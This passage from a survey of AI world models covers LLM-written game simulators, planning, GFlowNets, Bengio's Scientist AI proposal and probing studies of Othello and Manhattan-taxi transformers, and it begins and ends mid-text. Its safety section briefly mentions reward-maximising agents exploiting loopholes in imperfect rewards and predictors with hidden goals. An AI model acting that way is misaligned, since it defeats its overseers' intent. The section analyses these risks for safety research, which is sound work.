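A third symbolic system, AlexNot, works on puzzles in which the agent does not act. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change, and the solver must produce the result of the same change on a new grid. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes how AlexNot, which uses no neural network, searches for the programs that best compress the examples. It evolves candidate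 programs through variation and selection, and simple pattern detectors guide the search.

AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger say this matches the top three contest scores of 2025 at less than a 5,000th of the cost, though those scores came from a different, private set of puzzles. Combined with the neural network system that won the contest, AlexNot scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. So a search for short programs can find some unfamiliar rules very cheaply, but on its own it misses most of them.

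### The synthesis loop

All of these systems search a space of rules that people designed. A language model can write in an ordinary programming language instead, and it brings some knowledge of how doors, keys and games usually work. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, built an agent around this idea. Its loop, applied to the coloured doors, runs as follows:

1. Collect transitions. The agent acts at random at first and records each state, action and result. Say it has pressed a red plate in a room with only a red door, which opened, and a blue plate in a room with a red door and a blue door, where only the blue one opened.
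2. Propose a program. The language model sees part of the record and writes "a press opens every door".
3. Replay the record. The agent runs the program on each recorded state and action and compares the prediction with what happened.
4. Find a mismatch. The first transition fits. In the second, the program predicts that the red door opens too, and it did not.
5. Repair. The language model receives the failed case and writes "a press opens blue doors". This fixes the second transition but breaks the first, so the replay rejects it. The next attempt, "a press opens doors of the plate's colour", fits both.
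6. Plan. To get through a red door, the agent searches for actions that lead there according to the program, and finds "press the red plate".
7. Act. The agent carries out the plan, adds the results to its record, and goes back to step 3.

Steps 3 to 5 depend on replay verification, which means running a world model on recorded actions and checking that it reproduces the recorded observations. The check should cover the whole record because a repair aimed at the latest surprise can easily break predictions that were correct. *Workspace Optimization* (Sarafian, Kaplun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game character that usually moves one cell when the player presses "left", but is then blocked by a wall. A patch that fits the blocked move may fail on an earlier one in which the character did move, which shows that the rule needs a condition about walls. The paper's system also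 keeps the code that predicts the game separate from its reading of the screen, because a failed prediction might come from either and the two need different repairs.

The agent also has to decide which program to repair. WorldCoder keeps every version and estimates the chance that one more repair will make it perfect. For a version that reproduces a fraction h of the record, the initial estimate is a Beta(1 + 5h, 1 + 5(1 − h)) distribution. Each failed repair adds 1 to the second parameter. A version that gets 60% right starts with a mean of 0.57, compared with 0.50 for one that gets 50% right. After two failed repairs, the 60% version's mean falls to 0.44, and the agent will usually try the other one.

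Tang and colleagues also require the program to be optimistic, meaning that it must include some way to reach the goal as well as fit the record. If the agent has to open a door with a key it has never touched, an optimistic program might give a reward for touching the key. This may well be false, but it sends the agent to the key, where it learns something. The requirement made little difference in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, which gives frequent rewards. In harder grid games with rare rewards, an agent starting from scratch needed it to succeed.

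In Sokoban, WorldCoder had a working model after 50 actions, while neural network methods took over a million steps to learn puzzles with two boxes. The language model, GPT-4, had almost certainly learned about Sokoban in training, but it solved only 15% of basic levels when it chose the moves directly. What it had learned was therefore much more useful when written as a program that a planner could run. The program cost about $15 to write and nothing to use afterwards. WorldCoder could not solve levels with five or more boxes, because its planner was too weak. Tang and colleagues also showed that the agent can carry its code over to new environments, where it has to learn only the new objects.

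### How accurate does the program have to be?

A program that predicts correctly most of the time can still be useless for planning. In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) had a language model write programs for 18 simulated environments. The model received a written description of each environment and, for most of them, about ten recorded episodes. A tree search chose whether the model would write new lines, improve a program's predictions or fix a crash. The table shows the share of recorded transitions that the programs predicted correctly and how well an agent planned with them, where 0 is random play and 1 is planning with the real environment.

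| Language model and type of action | Accuracy | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, choice from a list | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, choice from a list | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3, continuous | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, continuous | 0.40 | 0.26 |

In a separate game about fighting monsters, a program with 58% accuracy did no better than random play, and one with 71% accuracy scored 0.31. Only a perfect program scored 1. According to Dainese and colleagues, the programs often fail to predict how an episode ends, especially when it ends in success, which is rare in the recorded data. Their accuracy measure gives equal weight to the next state, the reward and whether the episode is over. If one transition in 1,000 reaches the goal, and a program gets everything right except that transition's reward and ending, its accuracy is 99.93%, but a planner using it will never find the goal.

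### Many small programs

WorldCoder requires a world without chance, since its program has to reproduce every transition exactly. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, use hundreds of small programs instead of one large one. Each program covers one regularity, such as "a player who touches a skull dies". A language model writes the programs, and a numerical method then fits a weight to each. The model multiplies their predictions together, with the weights as exponents:

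P(next observation | history) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × …

A small program in PoE-World might predict that pressing a plate opens the door. PoE-World adds some noise to this prediction, for example by giving "open" a probability of 0.95 and "shut" 0.05, so the odds of the door opening are 19 to 1. Giving the program a weight of θ changes the odds to 19^θ to 1. With θ = 0.75 they are about 9 to 1, which is right for a door whose catch sticks one time in ten. When a program's condition does not hold, it assigns equal probability to every outcome, so it does not affect the overall prediction. PoE-World removes programs with very low weights.

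Fitting the weights does not separate causes from correlations. Suppose another small program encodes the rule that a lit lamp opens the door. If the lamp has always been lit exactly when the plate was pressed, any two positive weights that add up to 0.75 fit the record equally well. If the lamp's program gets most of the weight, the agent will expect the door to open when it lights the lamp with a battery, without pressing the plate.

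Piriyakulkij and colleagues handle hidden state by letting each program read the whole history, for example to compute how long a character has been falling. A shared list of hidden variables would have required revising every program whenever the list changed.

The researchers tested the system on two Atari games, with less than a minute of recorded play to learn from and at most 3,000 further steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, it collected the first key, both in the original game and in a rearranged level with more enemies. PPO had not done this after 20 million steps. In Pong, the system lost by about 12 points on average. This was better than the other methods with little data, but PPO won by 17 after 20 million steps. The system also depended on an object detector that they had to repair by hand for each game.

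The model for Montezuma's Revenge had more than 4,000 lines, while WorldCoder's had fewer than 100 and wrongly let the character fly. The longer model still predicted the whole next observation correctly only 31% of the time. Adding rules that exclude impossible scenes hardly changed that figure, but it raised the share of successful plans from two in nine to five in nine. Planning evidently depends on which mistakes remain as well as how many.

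Piriyakulkij and colleagues concluded that finding one large program was infeasible even for Atari games. A year later, *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write a single complete program for Montezuma's Revenge. Dong, Zheng and colleagues compared several steps of simulated play with the real game, and accuracy for the chosen actions was 48.7%, against 0.3% for PoE-World. They devised this measure themselves, and it suits a program that can run by itself, but the result still makes the earlier conclusion look premature. Splitting a model up can also backfire, as it did when Courtis and colleagues tied each rule to one type of object.

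### Inferring hidden cards

Card games combine chance with hidden information. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and five recorded matches, and had it write a program for the game. Such a program must compute the next state, the legal actions, whose turn it is, the rewards and what each player observes (*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, 2026). Lehrach and colleagues treat chance as an extra player who deals the cards or rolls the dice, so the rest of the program is deterministic and replay verification still works.

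To plan, the agent also needs to guess the hidden cards. The language model therefore writes an inference function, which takes what one player has seen and returns a complete history that could have led to it, including the deal. The agent replays this history through the program and checks that the player would have seen the same things. Suppose the deck has only a jack, a queen and a king, and I hold the queen. A function that deals my opponent the queen fails the check. But one that always deals my opponent the jack passes, even though the king is equally likely, because the check tests only whether a guess is possible, not how probable it is.

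In the "open deck" setting, the recorded matches include the hidden cards, so the agent can test the program's rules directly. In the "closed deck" setting, it never sees those cards and can only check that the history it infers reproduces its observations. In *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making*, Murphy (2026) gives the example of a program that rolls a six-sided die when the real one has four sides. Every roll from 1 to 4 is possible under both, so the program passes. But ten recorded rolls are 58 times more likely under the four-sided die, so description length would favour the right program, which a pass-or-fail test can't do.

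Synthesis worked for all five games without hidden information, including two that the researchers invented. The agent then played about as well as one that planned with the real rules, and it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro when that model chose its moves directly. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports a similar gap in Connect Four, where an agent with a perfectly accurate program beat the same language model by 29 games to 1. The paper's experiments cost about $2 in total.

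With hidden cards, the results depended on the game. A small version of poker took about 4 calls to the language model. Gin rummy used the whole budget of 500 calls, and the program still failed about a fifth of the tests. The inference function was right only about half the time, and less than a tenth of the time in the closed-deck setting. Lehrach and colleagues blame the scoring, in which players knock, lay off cards, count the leftovers and check for an undercut, because five recorded matches show too little of this process. Murphy calls learning the game's rules together with its inference function "just too hard".

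The agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of the ten games, including gin rummy. But Gemini forfeited many of its gin rummy games by failing to give a valid move, so the agent could do well even with a bad model of the game. A good match record is therefore weak evidence that the program is correct.

The systems that model an environment differ in what they search over and in which worlds they can handle:

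| System | Searches over | Chance | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema Networks | Sets of if-then rules | Not in learning | No |
| EMPA | Descriptions in a fixed game language | Yes | Sees all objects |
| Meta-interpretive learner | Logical rules built from templates | No | No |
| WorldCoder | Whole Python programs | No | No |
| Code World Models (2024) | Partial and whole Python programs | No | No |
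| PoE-World | Many small programs and their weights | Yes | Uses the history |
| Programs for card games (2025) | A game program and an inference function | As an extra player | Samples possible histories |

### Programs that fit the record and are still wrong

The two recorded presses in the synthesis loop also fit the rule "a press opens the door nearest the plate", if each door happened to be next to its own plate. Replay cannot show that this rule is wrong until the agent has pressed a plate whose nearest door has a different colour. If a program passes 300 transitions that were not used to write it, we can be 95% confident that it is wrong on fewer than 1% of transitions of that kind, but we cannot assume the same for a new level.

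In the closed-deck version of a bargaining game, Lehrach and colleagues found that the inference function passed every test on the five recorded matches but only 67% of tests on new ones. The agent can reduce this risk of overfitting by seeking out situations where two programs that fit its data so far make different predictions, but it has to think of both programs first.

Continuous quantities make a wrong program harder to notice. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) describes a robot arm with two joints, where the state lists the joint angles and the position of the fingertip. Three language models wrote programs for this arm, and all the programs moved the fingertip as if it were a free point, although the joint angles determine its position. Over a single step the error is tiny. Suppose a straight arm 20 centimetres long turns at one radian per second, and the program moves the fingertip in a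 straight line at its current speed. After a fiftieth of a second the error is 0.04 millimetres, which any reasonable tolerance for noise would accept. After one second, the program puts the fingertip 28 centimetres from the shoulder, beyond the arm's reach. Replaying long stretches of the record, instead of one step at a time, would catch this mistake.

Large programs are also hard to inspect, since nobody can easily read 4,000 lines to see how an agent models a game. One way around this is to model only part of the game. For text-based games whose full rules were too hard to learn, Murphy had a language model write a program that predicts only whether a move is legal. The programs made no errors in tests on 145 games. Such a checker can help a weak player a lot. Illegal moves had caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition, and with the checker, Flash did better than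 the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 16 games. But the checker doesn't predict what happens after a move, so the language model still has to judge where each legal move leads.

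## How does an agent reason from its model about a situation it has never met?

An agent with a good world model still has to work out what follows from it. Suppose our agent learned about plates, lamps and doors in rooms with one door each, and now enters a corridor with two doors in a row. One plate lies in front of the first door and another between the doors. As before, pressing a plate lights its lamp and opens its door with probability 0.9. If the catch sticks, the agent can step off and press again. The second lamp has a dead bulb, but the agent doesn't know this. The agent can still apply its rules in the corridor because they cover plates and doors wherever they are.

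### Different questions for the same model

The agent predicts forwards by applying its transition function to the current state, then to the result. Pressing each plate once opens its door with probability 0.9. If the catches stick independently, pressing both plates opens both doors with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The agent has no record of a corridor that could have given it this number.

The agent can find a plan by searching backwards from its goal, which is to be past the second door. To walk through that door, it must be between the two doors, and the second door must be open. Pressing the second plate opens that door, and the agent must be between the doors to do that too. To get there, it must walk through the first door, so it must first press the first plate, which is right in front of it. The plan is therefore to press the first plate, walk through the first door, press the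 second plate, and walk through the second door. The agent never has to consider the lamps, because no action in the plan depends on them. An agent that believed lamps opened doors would plan to light the second lamp, and would fail because the bulb is dead.

The agent can also explain a surprise. On a later visit, it looks through the first door and sees that the second lamp is dark but the second door is open. It can't see the second plate, on which somebody leaves a heavy box half the time. According to the model it learned, a dark lamp means nothing is pressing the plate, so the door should be shut. The model therefore gives this observation a probability of zero, and the agent can explain the observation only by allowing for faults. For example, it could assume that one bulb in 50 is dead and that somebody props open one door in 500.

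| Explanation | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dead bulb, box on the plate, catch released | 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Good bulb, no box, door propped open | 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.002 | 0.00098 |

The dead bulb is about nine times as likely as the propped door, so the agent should give it a probability of 0.9. Explanations that need both are too unlikely to matter. If the agent had never considered dead bulbs, it would have concluded that somebody had propped the door open.

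Zhu gives the general procedure for updating such beliefs while acting. The agent first predicts how its action changes the hidden state, then reweights each possible state by how well it explains the new observation:

P(s' | new history) ∝ P(o' | s') × the sum over s of P(s' | s, a) × P(s | old history).

If the agent now steps on the second plate itself and the lamp stays dark, it can be certain that the bulb is dead.

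Counterfactual questions combine explanation and prediction. Suppose that on another day, with no box on the plate, the agent opens the first door, sees that the second is shut and turns back. Would it have reached the end if it had pressed the second plate? Judea Pearl's procedure has three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the hidden facts. The first catch released, since the first door opened. The agent has learned nothing about the second catch, and still thinks the bulb is dead with probability 0.9.
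2. Change the action. Replace "turn back" with "press the second plate", and leave the hidden facts alone.
3. Predict again. The second door opens with probability 0.9, and the lamp probably stays dark.

The answer is 0.9. On a fresh visit, the same plan has only a 0.81 chance of working, because the first catch might stick too.

### The cost of searching

The plan for the corridor has four actions. If the agent can choose among six actions at each step, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 plans of that length, and a computer can check them all immediately. A corridor with ten doors takes twenty actions. That allows about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ plans, and checking them at a million per second would take 116 years.

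Most of this effort is wasted, because many plans lead to the same state. With ten doors there are only 11 places to stand and 2¹⁰ combinations of open and shut doors, which makes 11,264 states. A planner that keeps a record of the states it has already reached can search these easily, but with thirty doors there are 33 billion.

Classical planners, which work on descriptions like those of STRIPS, reduce the search by estimating how far each state is from the goal. They often calculate this estimate as if actions never undid anything, which makes the problem much easier to solve. In the corridor with thirty doors, the estimate starts at 60 actions and falls by one with every correct move, so the planner hardly has to search. The estimate can be badly wrong in a puzzle like Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out.

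Tree search is more common in games. It simulates many continuations from the current position, mostly of the moves that have done best so far. A rule about a class of objects can make search unnecessary. For example, the rule "at any shut door, press its plate and walk through" gets an agent past thirty doors as easily as two.

In 2023, language models were much better at describing such problems than at searching for solutions, so researchers connected them to planners. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built LLM+P, in which a language model translates a problem from English into a formal planning language, a classical planner solves it, and the model translates the plan back into English. A person still had to write the rules for the actions. In RAP, by Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), the language model predicts the state each action would lead to, and a tree search selects which actions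 to explore further. This needs no handwritten rules, but every simulated step requires a call to the language model and may be wrong. More recent systems, such as the one Lehrach and colleagues built for card games, avoid these calls by having the language model write the simulator as a program.

### A small world model and a large inference network

A tree search starts from nothing with each new question. Bengio and Hu (2023), in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, compare this to a scientist who never went to school and has to work out every answer from scratch. They want a network to do the slow work during training so that it can answer quickly later, an approach called amortised inference.

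They define reasoning as knowledge plus inference. The knowledge is a world model, and inference means finding the few likely values of

P(solution | query, knowledge),

where a solution can include an explanation as well as the answer itself. They argue that the two parts need very different capacities. The world model should contain the fewest pieces of knowledge that explain the data, because all of its information has to come from real observations and a model with too much capacity will overfit them. The inference network should be as large as possible. Go, for example, has only a few rules, but a network needs to be very large to play it at champion level.

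The world model could be a neural network that scores how well an answer fits a question, rather than a list of rules. Whatever its form, Bengio and Hu want it to consist of reusable parts and to represent causes. They also want it to include a measure of its own uncertainty, because many models usually fit the same data.

The world model is then used to train the inference network. In the corridor example, the three rules about plates, lamps and doors could generate millions of imaginary buildings, some with dead bulbs and some with twenty doors. For each building, the training program might have the network infer which plates are down from the lamps and doors, then use the world model to check how well the answer fits. Real data do not limit the number of such exercises, so even a huge network would not easily overfit. But it would learn any mistakes in the world model.

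In their view, the main weakness of language models is that a single network does both jobs. Training it to answer well can leave it with an implicit world model far more complicated than the world requires, which would explain some of its failures in new situations.

### Generative flow networks

A question may have several good answers, and an inference network should be able to give all of them. Bengio's group developed generative flow networks (GFlowNets) for this purpose. A GFlowNet builds an answer in small steps and learns to produce each complete answer with a probability proportional to its score, or reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead looks for the single answer with the highest reward.

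Deleu and colleagues (2022) used a generative flow network (GFlowNet) to sample causal graphs. The network starts from a graph with no arrows. At each step, it either adds an arrow that does not create a cycle or stops. The reward of a finished graph is its prior probability times the probability of the data given that graph. Suppose only two arrows are possible, from plate to lamp and from plate to door, and the rewards are 1 for no arrows, 1 for the lamp arrow alone, 2 for the door arrow alone and 16 for both.

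We can picture the total reward as 20 units of water flowing from the empty graph to the finished ones. The amount that stops at each graph must equal that graph's reward, and any water that flows into a graph must either stop there or flow on.

| Graph so far | Stop | Add plate → lamp | Add plate → door |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Plate → lamp | 1 | – | 8 |
| Plate → door | 2 | 8 | – |
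| Both arrows | 16 | – | – |

The network chooses each step in proportion to the flow. It can build the graph with both arrows in two orders, one with probability 9/20 × 8/9 and the other with probability 10/20 × 8/10, which add up to the required 16/20. Without the flow condition, the network might favour graphs merely because it can build them in many ways. For example, it can add four arrows in 24 different orders.

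With ten variables, nobody could write out this table for all 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs. The network instead estimates the flows and adjusts its estimates wherever the flows in and out of a graph don't match. If the flows matched everywhere, the network's samples would follow the correct probabilities. The samples would still reflect only what the data can show, so if the agent has only watched the lamp room, the network should keep sampling graphs for both versions of it.

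### From the separation to Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses this separation in its proposal for a safer AI, called Scientist AI. Its world model generates causal theories, written in words or formal logic. Each theory's weight is proportional to how well it predicts the data times a prior that halves with every extra bit of the theory's length. An inference network takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability of that answer, averaged over the theories.

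Exact averaging is infeasible even for everyday questions. It is easy to estimate how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained, but estimating how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet requires adding up every other way the grass could have got wet, including sprinklers and snow. The network learns to approximate such sums.

The proposal gives several reasons to expect this to be safer than training an agent to earn rewards. One is that averaging guards against overconfidence. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but an action is harmless under one and disastrous under the other. Ordinary training may settle on either theory, whereas the average gives a 50% chance of disaster, which is enough reason to block the action. The system is also supposed to have no goals. It keeps no memory between questions, and each question has one correct probability, so a perfectly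 trained network would have no freedom to choose answers for their effects. More computing power should bring a real network closer to that probability, whereas it can help a reward-maximising agent find more loopholes in an imperfect reward.

A user could still turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and then doing it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using it as a guardrail on itself as well as on other systems. They also say that methods like GFlowNets have so far worked only on short theories in narrow fields.

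Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build the system. Its main result since then is a theoretical safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper's design divides the work differently, with a network called the Predictor giving the probability of any statement, either directly or by averaging over explanations that an "Explainer" proposes and the Predictor evaluates. The safety argument depends more on how the Predictor learns than on keeping the world model small.

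The training data distinguish "someone wrote that the earth is flat" from "the earth is flat", so that the Predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers, though it can still predict those effects. Publishing a forecast may change the outcome it predicts, so the Predictor treats publication as an intervention, and the software around it looks for a forecast that would still be correct after it is published.

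The main theorem sorts all possible Predictors into groups with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. At every stage of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

This follows in a few lines from the definitions, so the argument depends on the claim that C and R are small. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that neither can be computed in practice. To suggest how small R might be, they imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users over 100 risky turns each, the Predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 turns. If one Predictor in 100 made each such error, independently of the others, the share that made them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a single false belief or hidden goal could cause all 10,000 errors.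 The theorem does not assume independence, and without that assumption the example is little help in estimating R.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) makes clear that the argument also leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and agents built on top of the Predictor. LawZero has not yet shown a working Scientist AI. It plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' models, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

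### Can one network do both jobs?

Jürgen Schmidhuber designed agents with a separate world model and controller in 1990, but in 2018 he proposed merging them into "One Big Net" by training a single network to reproduce what both had learned. *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026), an attendee's notes, records him comparing this to a brain, which is one world model with many compartments. A large network could learn which compartments to use for a given problem.

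Zhu gives a mathematical reason why one network could be enough. The probability of an action and the observation that follows it is

P(action, next observation | history) = P(action | history) × P(next observation | history, action).

The first factor is a policy and the second is a world model. A network that learns the joint distribution on the left has learned both and can use the same internal features for each.

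If a single network really contains a consistent world model, its answers to related questions should agree. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested this on seven recent language models, none of which had Scientist AI's training. The models read short records, such as the track record of a news source or a log of faults in a machine. In separate conversations, Potash asked for the probability of an event X, the probability of each hidden cause z, and the probability of X given each cause. The answers should satisfy

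P(X) = the sum over z of P(z) × P(X | z).

In the lamp room, for instance, a model might assign a probability of 0.5 to the plate being pressed, and a probability of 0.9 to the door being open if the plate is pressed and 0 if it isn't. The model should then assign an overall probability of 0.45 to the door being open.

GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its calculated ones by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were much less consistent, especially on claims that combined several linked facts. Some of their contradictions remained no matter how Potash worded the question, so averaging repeated answers would not remove them. Nearly all the models passed a simpler test of whether their answers about interventions agreed with one another.

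Models' behavior provides similar evidence. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that a single inferred belief accounts for 60% to 90% of the variation in the actions of highly capable models, and much less of it in weaker ones.

At least for small problems, these results count against Bengio and Hu's expectation that one network would struggle to do both jobs. They do not show that the implicit world model is correct. Even GPT-6.1 Sol's answers differed from the true probabilities by the equivalent of about 8 percentage points near even odds, several times its inconsistency. The questions also had only a few possible hidden causes, so the results provide little evidence about long plans or unfamiliar rules. The argument for separating the two jobs also rests partly on how much data a learner needs, which neither study measured.

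### When the model is wrong

If a model predicts each step with 99% accuracy and its errors are independent, only about 37% of its 100-step predictions will be right at every step. Raising that to 90% would require an error rate of at most about one in 950 steps. Not every mistake ruins a plan, but some make later mistakes more likely, which this calculation leaves out. A wrong prediction can describe a state unlike any in the model's training data, and the next prediction from that state is likely to be less accurate.

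A planner can make a model's errors more harmful because it looks for the plan with the best predicted result. Suppose it compares 100 plans that each work half the time, using a model that rates 98% of such plans correctly but wrongly gives the other 2% a perfect score. The chance that at least one of the 100 has a false perfect score is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, and the planner will choose it. With only ten plans, the chance would be 18%. Comparing more plans with a flawed model can therefore make an agent more likely to choose one because of the model's mistakes. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call such plans "false treasures" and blame them on models that are too confident in one explanation.

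The most common remedy is to replan. In model predictive control, which Zhu describes, the agent plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action, looks at the result and plans again. In the corridor, an agent that presses each plate once and walks on without checking the door succeeds 81% of the time. If it notices when a door is stuck and presses the plate a second time, each door opens with probability 0.99 and the agent gets through 98% of the time. Replanning stops small errors from building up, but it can't help after a mistake the agent can't undo.

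New observations can also correct the model itself. At the Montreal workshop, Shuran Song described training robots inside a video model that predicts what the camera will see. On three of four tasks, this training gave better results on real robots than training in a conventional simulator. Updating the video model with recordings of the real robot improved the results further, because friction and sliding are hard to learn from video alone.

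Another remedy is to keep several models and compare them. In the example with 100 plans, suppose the agent has two models whose mistakes are independent, and uses the lower of their two scores. A plan then gets a false perfect score only if both models are wrong about it, which has a probability of 0.02² = 0.0004. The chance that at least one of the 100 plans gets a false perfect score falls from 87% to 4%.

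Where the models' predictions differ, the agent can act cautiously. Suppose it could also leave the corridor through a vent. One model gives the vent a success rate of 1.0 and the other gives it 0.7, while both give the doors 0.81. The vent has the better average, 0.85, but a cautious agent would choose the doors because the vent's lower estimate is below 0.81. MOReL, an algorithm by Kidambi and colleagues (2020) for learning from fixed records, goes further: when planning, it treats any step where its models' predictions differ by more than a set amount as leading to a dead end.

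Comparing models works only if they make different mistakes, and networks trained on the same records often make the same ones. If the agent has only watched the lamp room, all of its models may predict the door from the lamp, and they will then make the same prediction about what the battery will do. To notice the problem, the agent would need at least one model in which the plate opens the door. Caution also limits what the agent learns, since an agent that always avoids the vent never finds out which model was right about it. It can find out safely only through a test it can undo, such as looking inside before climbing in.

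## Do neural networks trained to predict learn a world model?

Most large neural networks have no separate world model. They learn to predict the next word, move or video frame, and any world model they contain must have formed along the way. Three claims about such a network are easy to confuse:

- **It encodes the state.** Someone who reads the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs, can tell whether the door is open.
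- **It predicts transitions correctly.** Given a state and an action, it predicts what follows, even in states that were rare in its training.
- **It predicts correctly after an intervention.** Only then is its world model causal.

A network trained only on observations of the lamp room could encode the lamp and the door perfectly, predict the undisturbed room correctly, and still wrongly predict that the door will open when somebody wires the lamp to a battery.

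### Reading the board in Othello

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. Each new disc must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 20 million lists of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, was given neither the board nor the rules, but its top prediction in new games was a legal move 99.99% of the time. A network trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still predicted a legal move 99.98% of the time, so memorised games can't explain the result.

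To test whether Othello-GPT tracked the board, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts from Othello-GPT's activations whether each square is empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares. Because a flexible probe might compute part of the board from traces of the moves, they also tried one on an untrained copy of the network, and it misclassified about 25% of squares.

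A probe can find information that the network never uses. The researchers therefore edited the activations partway through a prediction until the probe read a board with one square changed, then let the network finish. If the network relied on this internal board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the changed one. Judged against the changed board, the edit reduced mistakes from about 2.6 per board to 0.12 on 1,000 boards that can occur in play and 0.06 on 1,000 that cannot. The impossible boards are the closest this experiment comes to an intervention in the game, such as someone turning over a disc by hand. Othello-GPT cannot take such a change as input, so the researchers had to make it in the activations.

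Later work supports the finding that the network encodes the board. Li and colleagues needed a fairly complex probe because simple linear ones were wrong at least 20% of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes work if they label discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. It matched the models' features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without using labelled examples, and found that the models had learned similar features.

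A network that represents the board internally may not use that representation when it learns a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gave Othello networks 100 examples of a task whose answer depended only on the board, then checked whether each network gave the same answer for different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained to predict moves scored 0.70, and one with no previous training scored 0.71. The trained transformer did worse at giving different answers for different boards, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. It tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Predicting legal moves had evidently rewarded it more for telling apart boards with different legal moves than for tracking the position of every disc.

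### A map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". Some transformers learned from shortest routes and others from random walks. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal, and the transformer trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new trips.

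The researchers then tested whether the networks treated different routes to the same corner as leading to the same place. Two taxis that reach a corner by different routes and have the same destination have exactly the same possible continuations. A true map scores 1 on this test. The network trained on random walks scored 0.50, and the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10. The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, which had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Adding random errors to true routes at the network's error rate produced a much better map, which suggested that the network's errors were more than occasional slips.

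The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. This intervention changes how the taxi chooses its turns but not the streets, so an agent with a correct map should still complete its trips. Without detours, the network trained on shortest routes completed 99% of trips. It completed 66% with one turn in 100 replaced, and 6% with one in ten replaced. The random-walk network still completed 93% with half its turns replaced, but only 51% with three-quarters replaced.

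Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and found a good map. They could identify the taxi's current corner from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of corners. The network also used this information. When they edited the activations to move the taxi to a different corner next to its destination, the network produced the correct turn from the new corner in 93% of tests, compared with 8% when they inserted random corners. Another part of the activations represented the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but often failed to reach distant places.

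If the map is good, the illegal turns need another explanation. The network stores about 4,500 corners in a part of its activations with only about 244 main dimensions, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the current corner weakens, the signal for another corner can exceed it, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal at that other corner but not at the current one. Most such mix-ups are harmless, because corners with the same legal turns have similar representations. The signal was weakest when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the impossible map. The network's errors therefore followed a pattern, whereas those in the original comparison were scattered at random.

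Beckmann and colleagues checked this explanation by strengthening the signal for the correct corner after every move. The share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success under detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of the detour trips still failed, so losing track of its position is only part of why the network fails. Its map is also incomplete. When the researchers inserted a corner and a turn, the correct next corner showed the largest increase for only 77% of streets.

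The networks trained on more direct routes were much worse:

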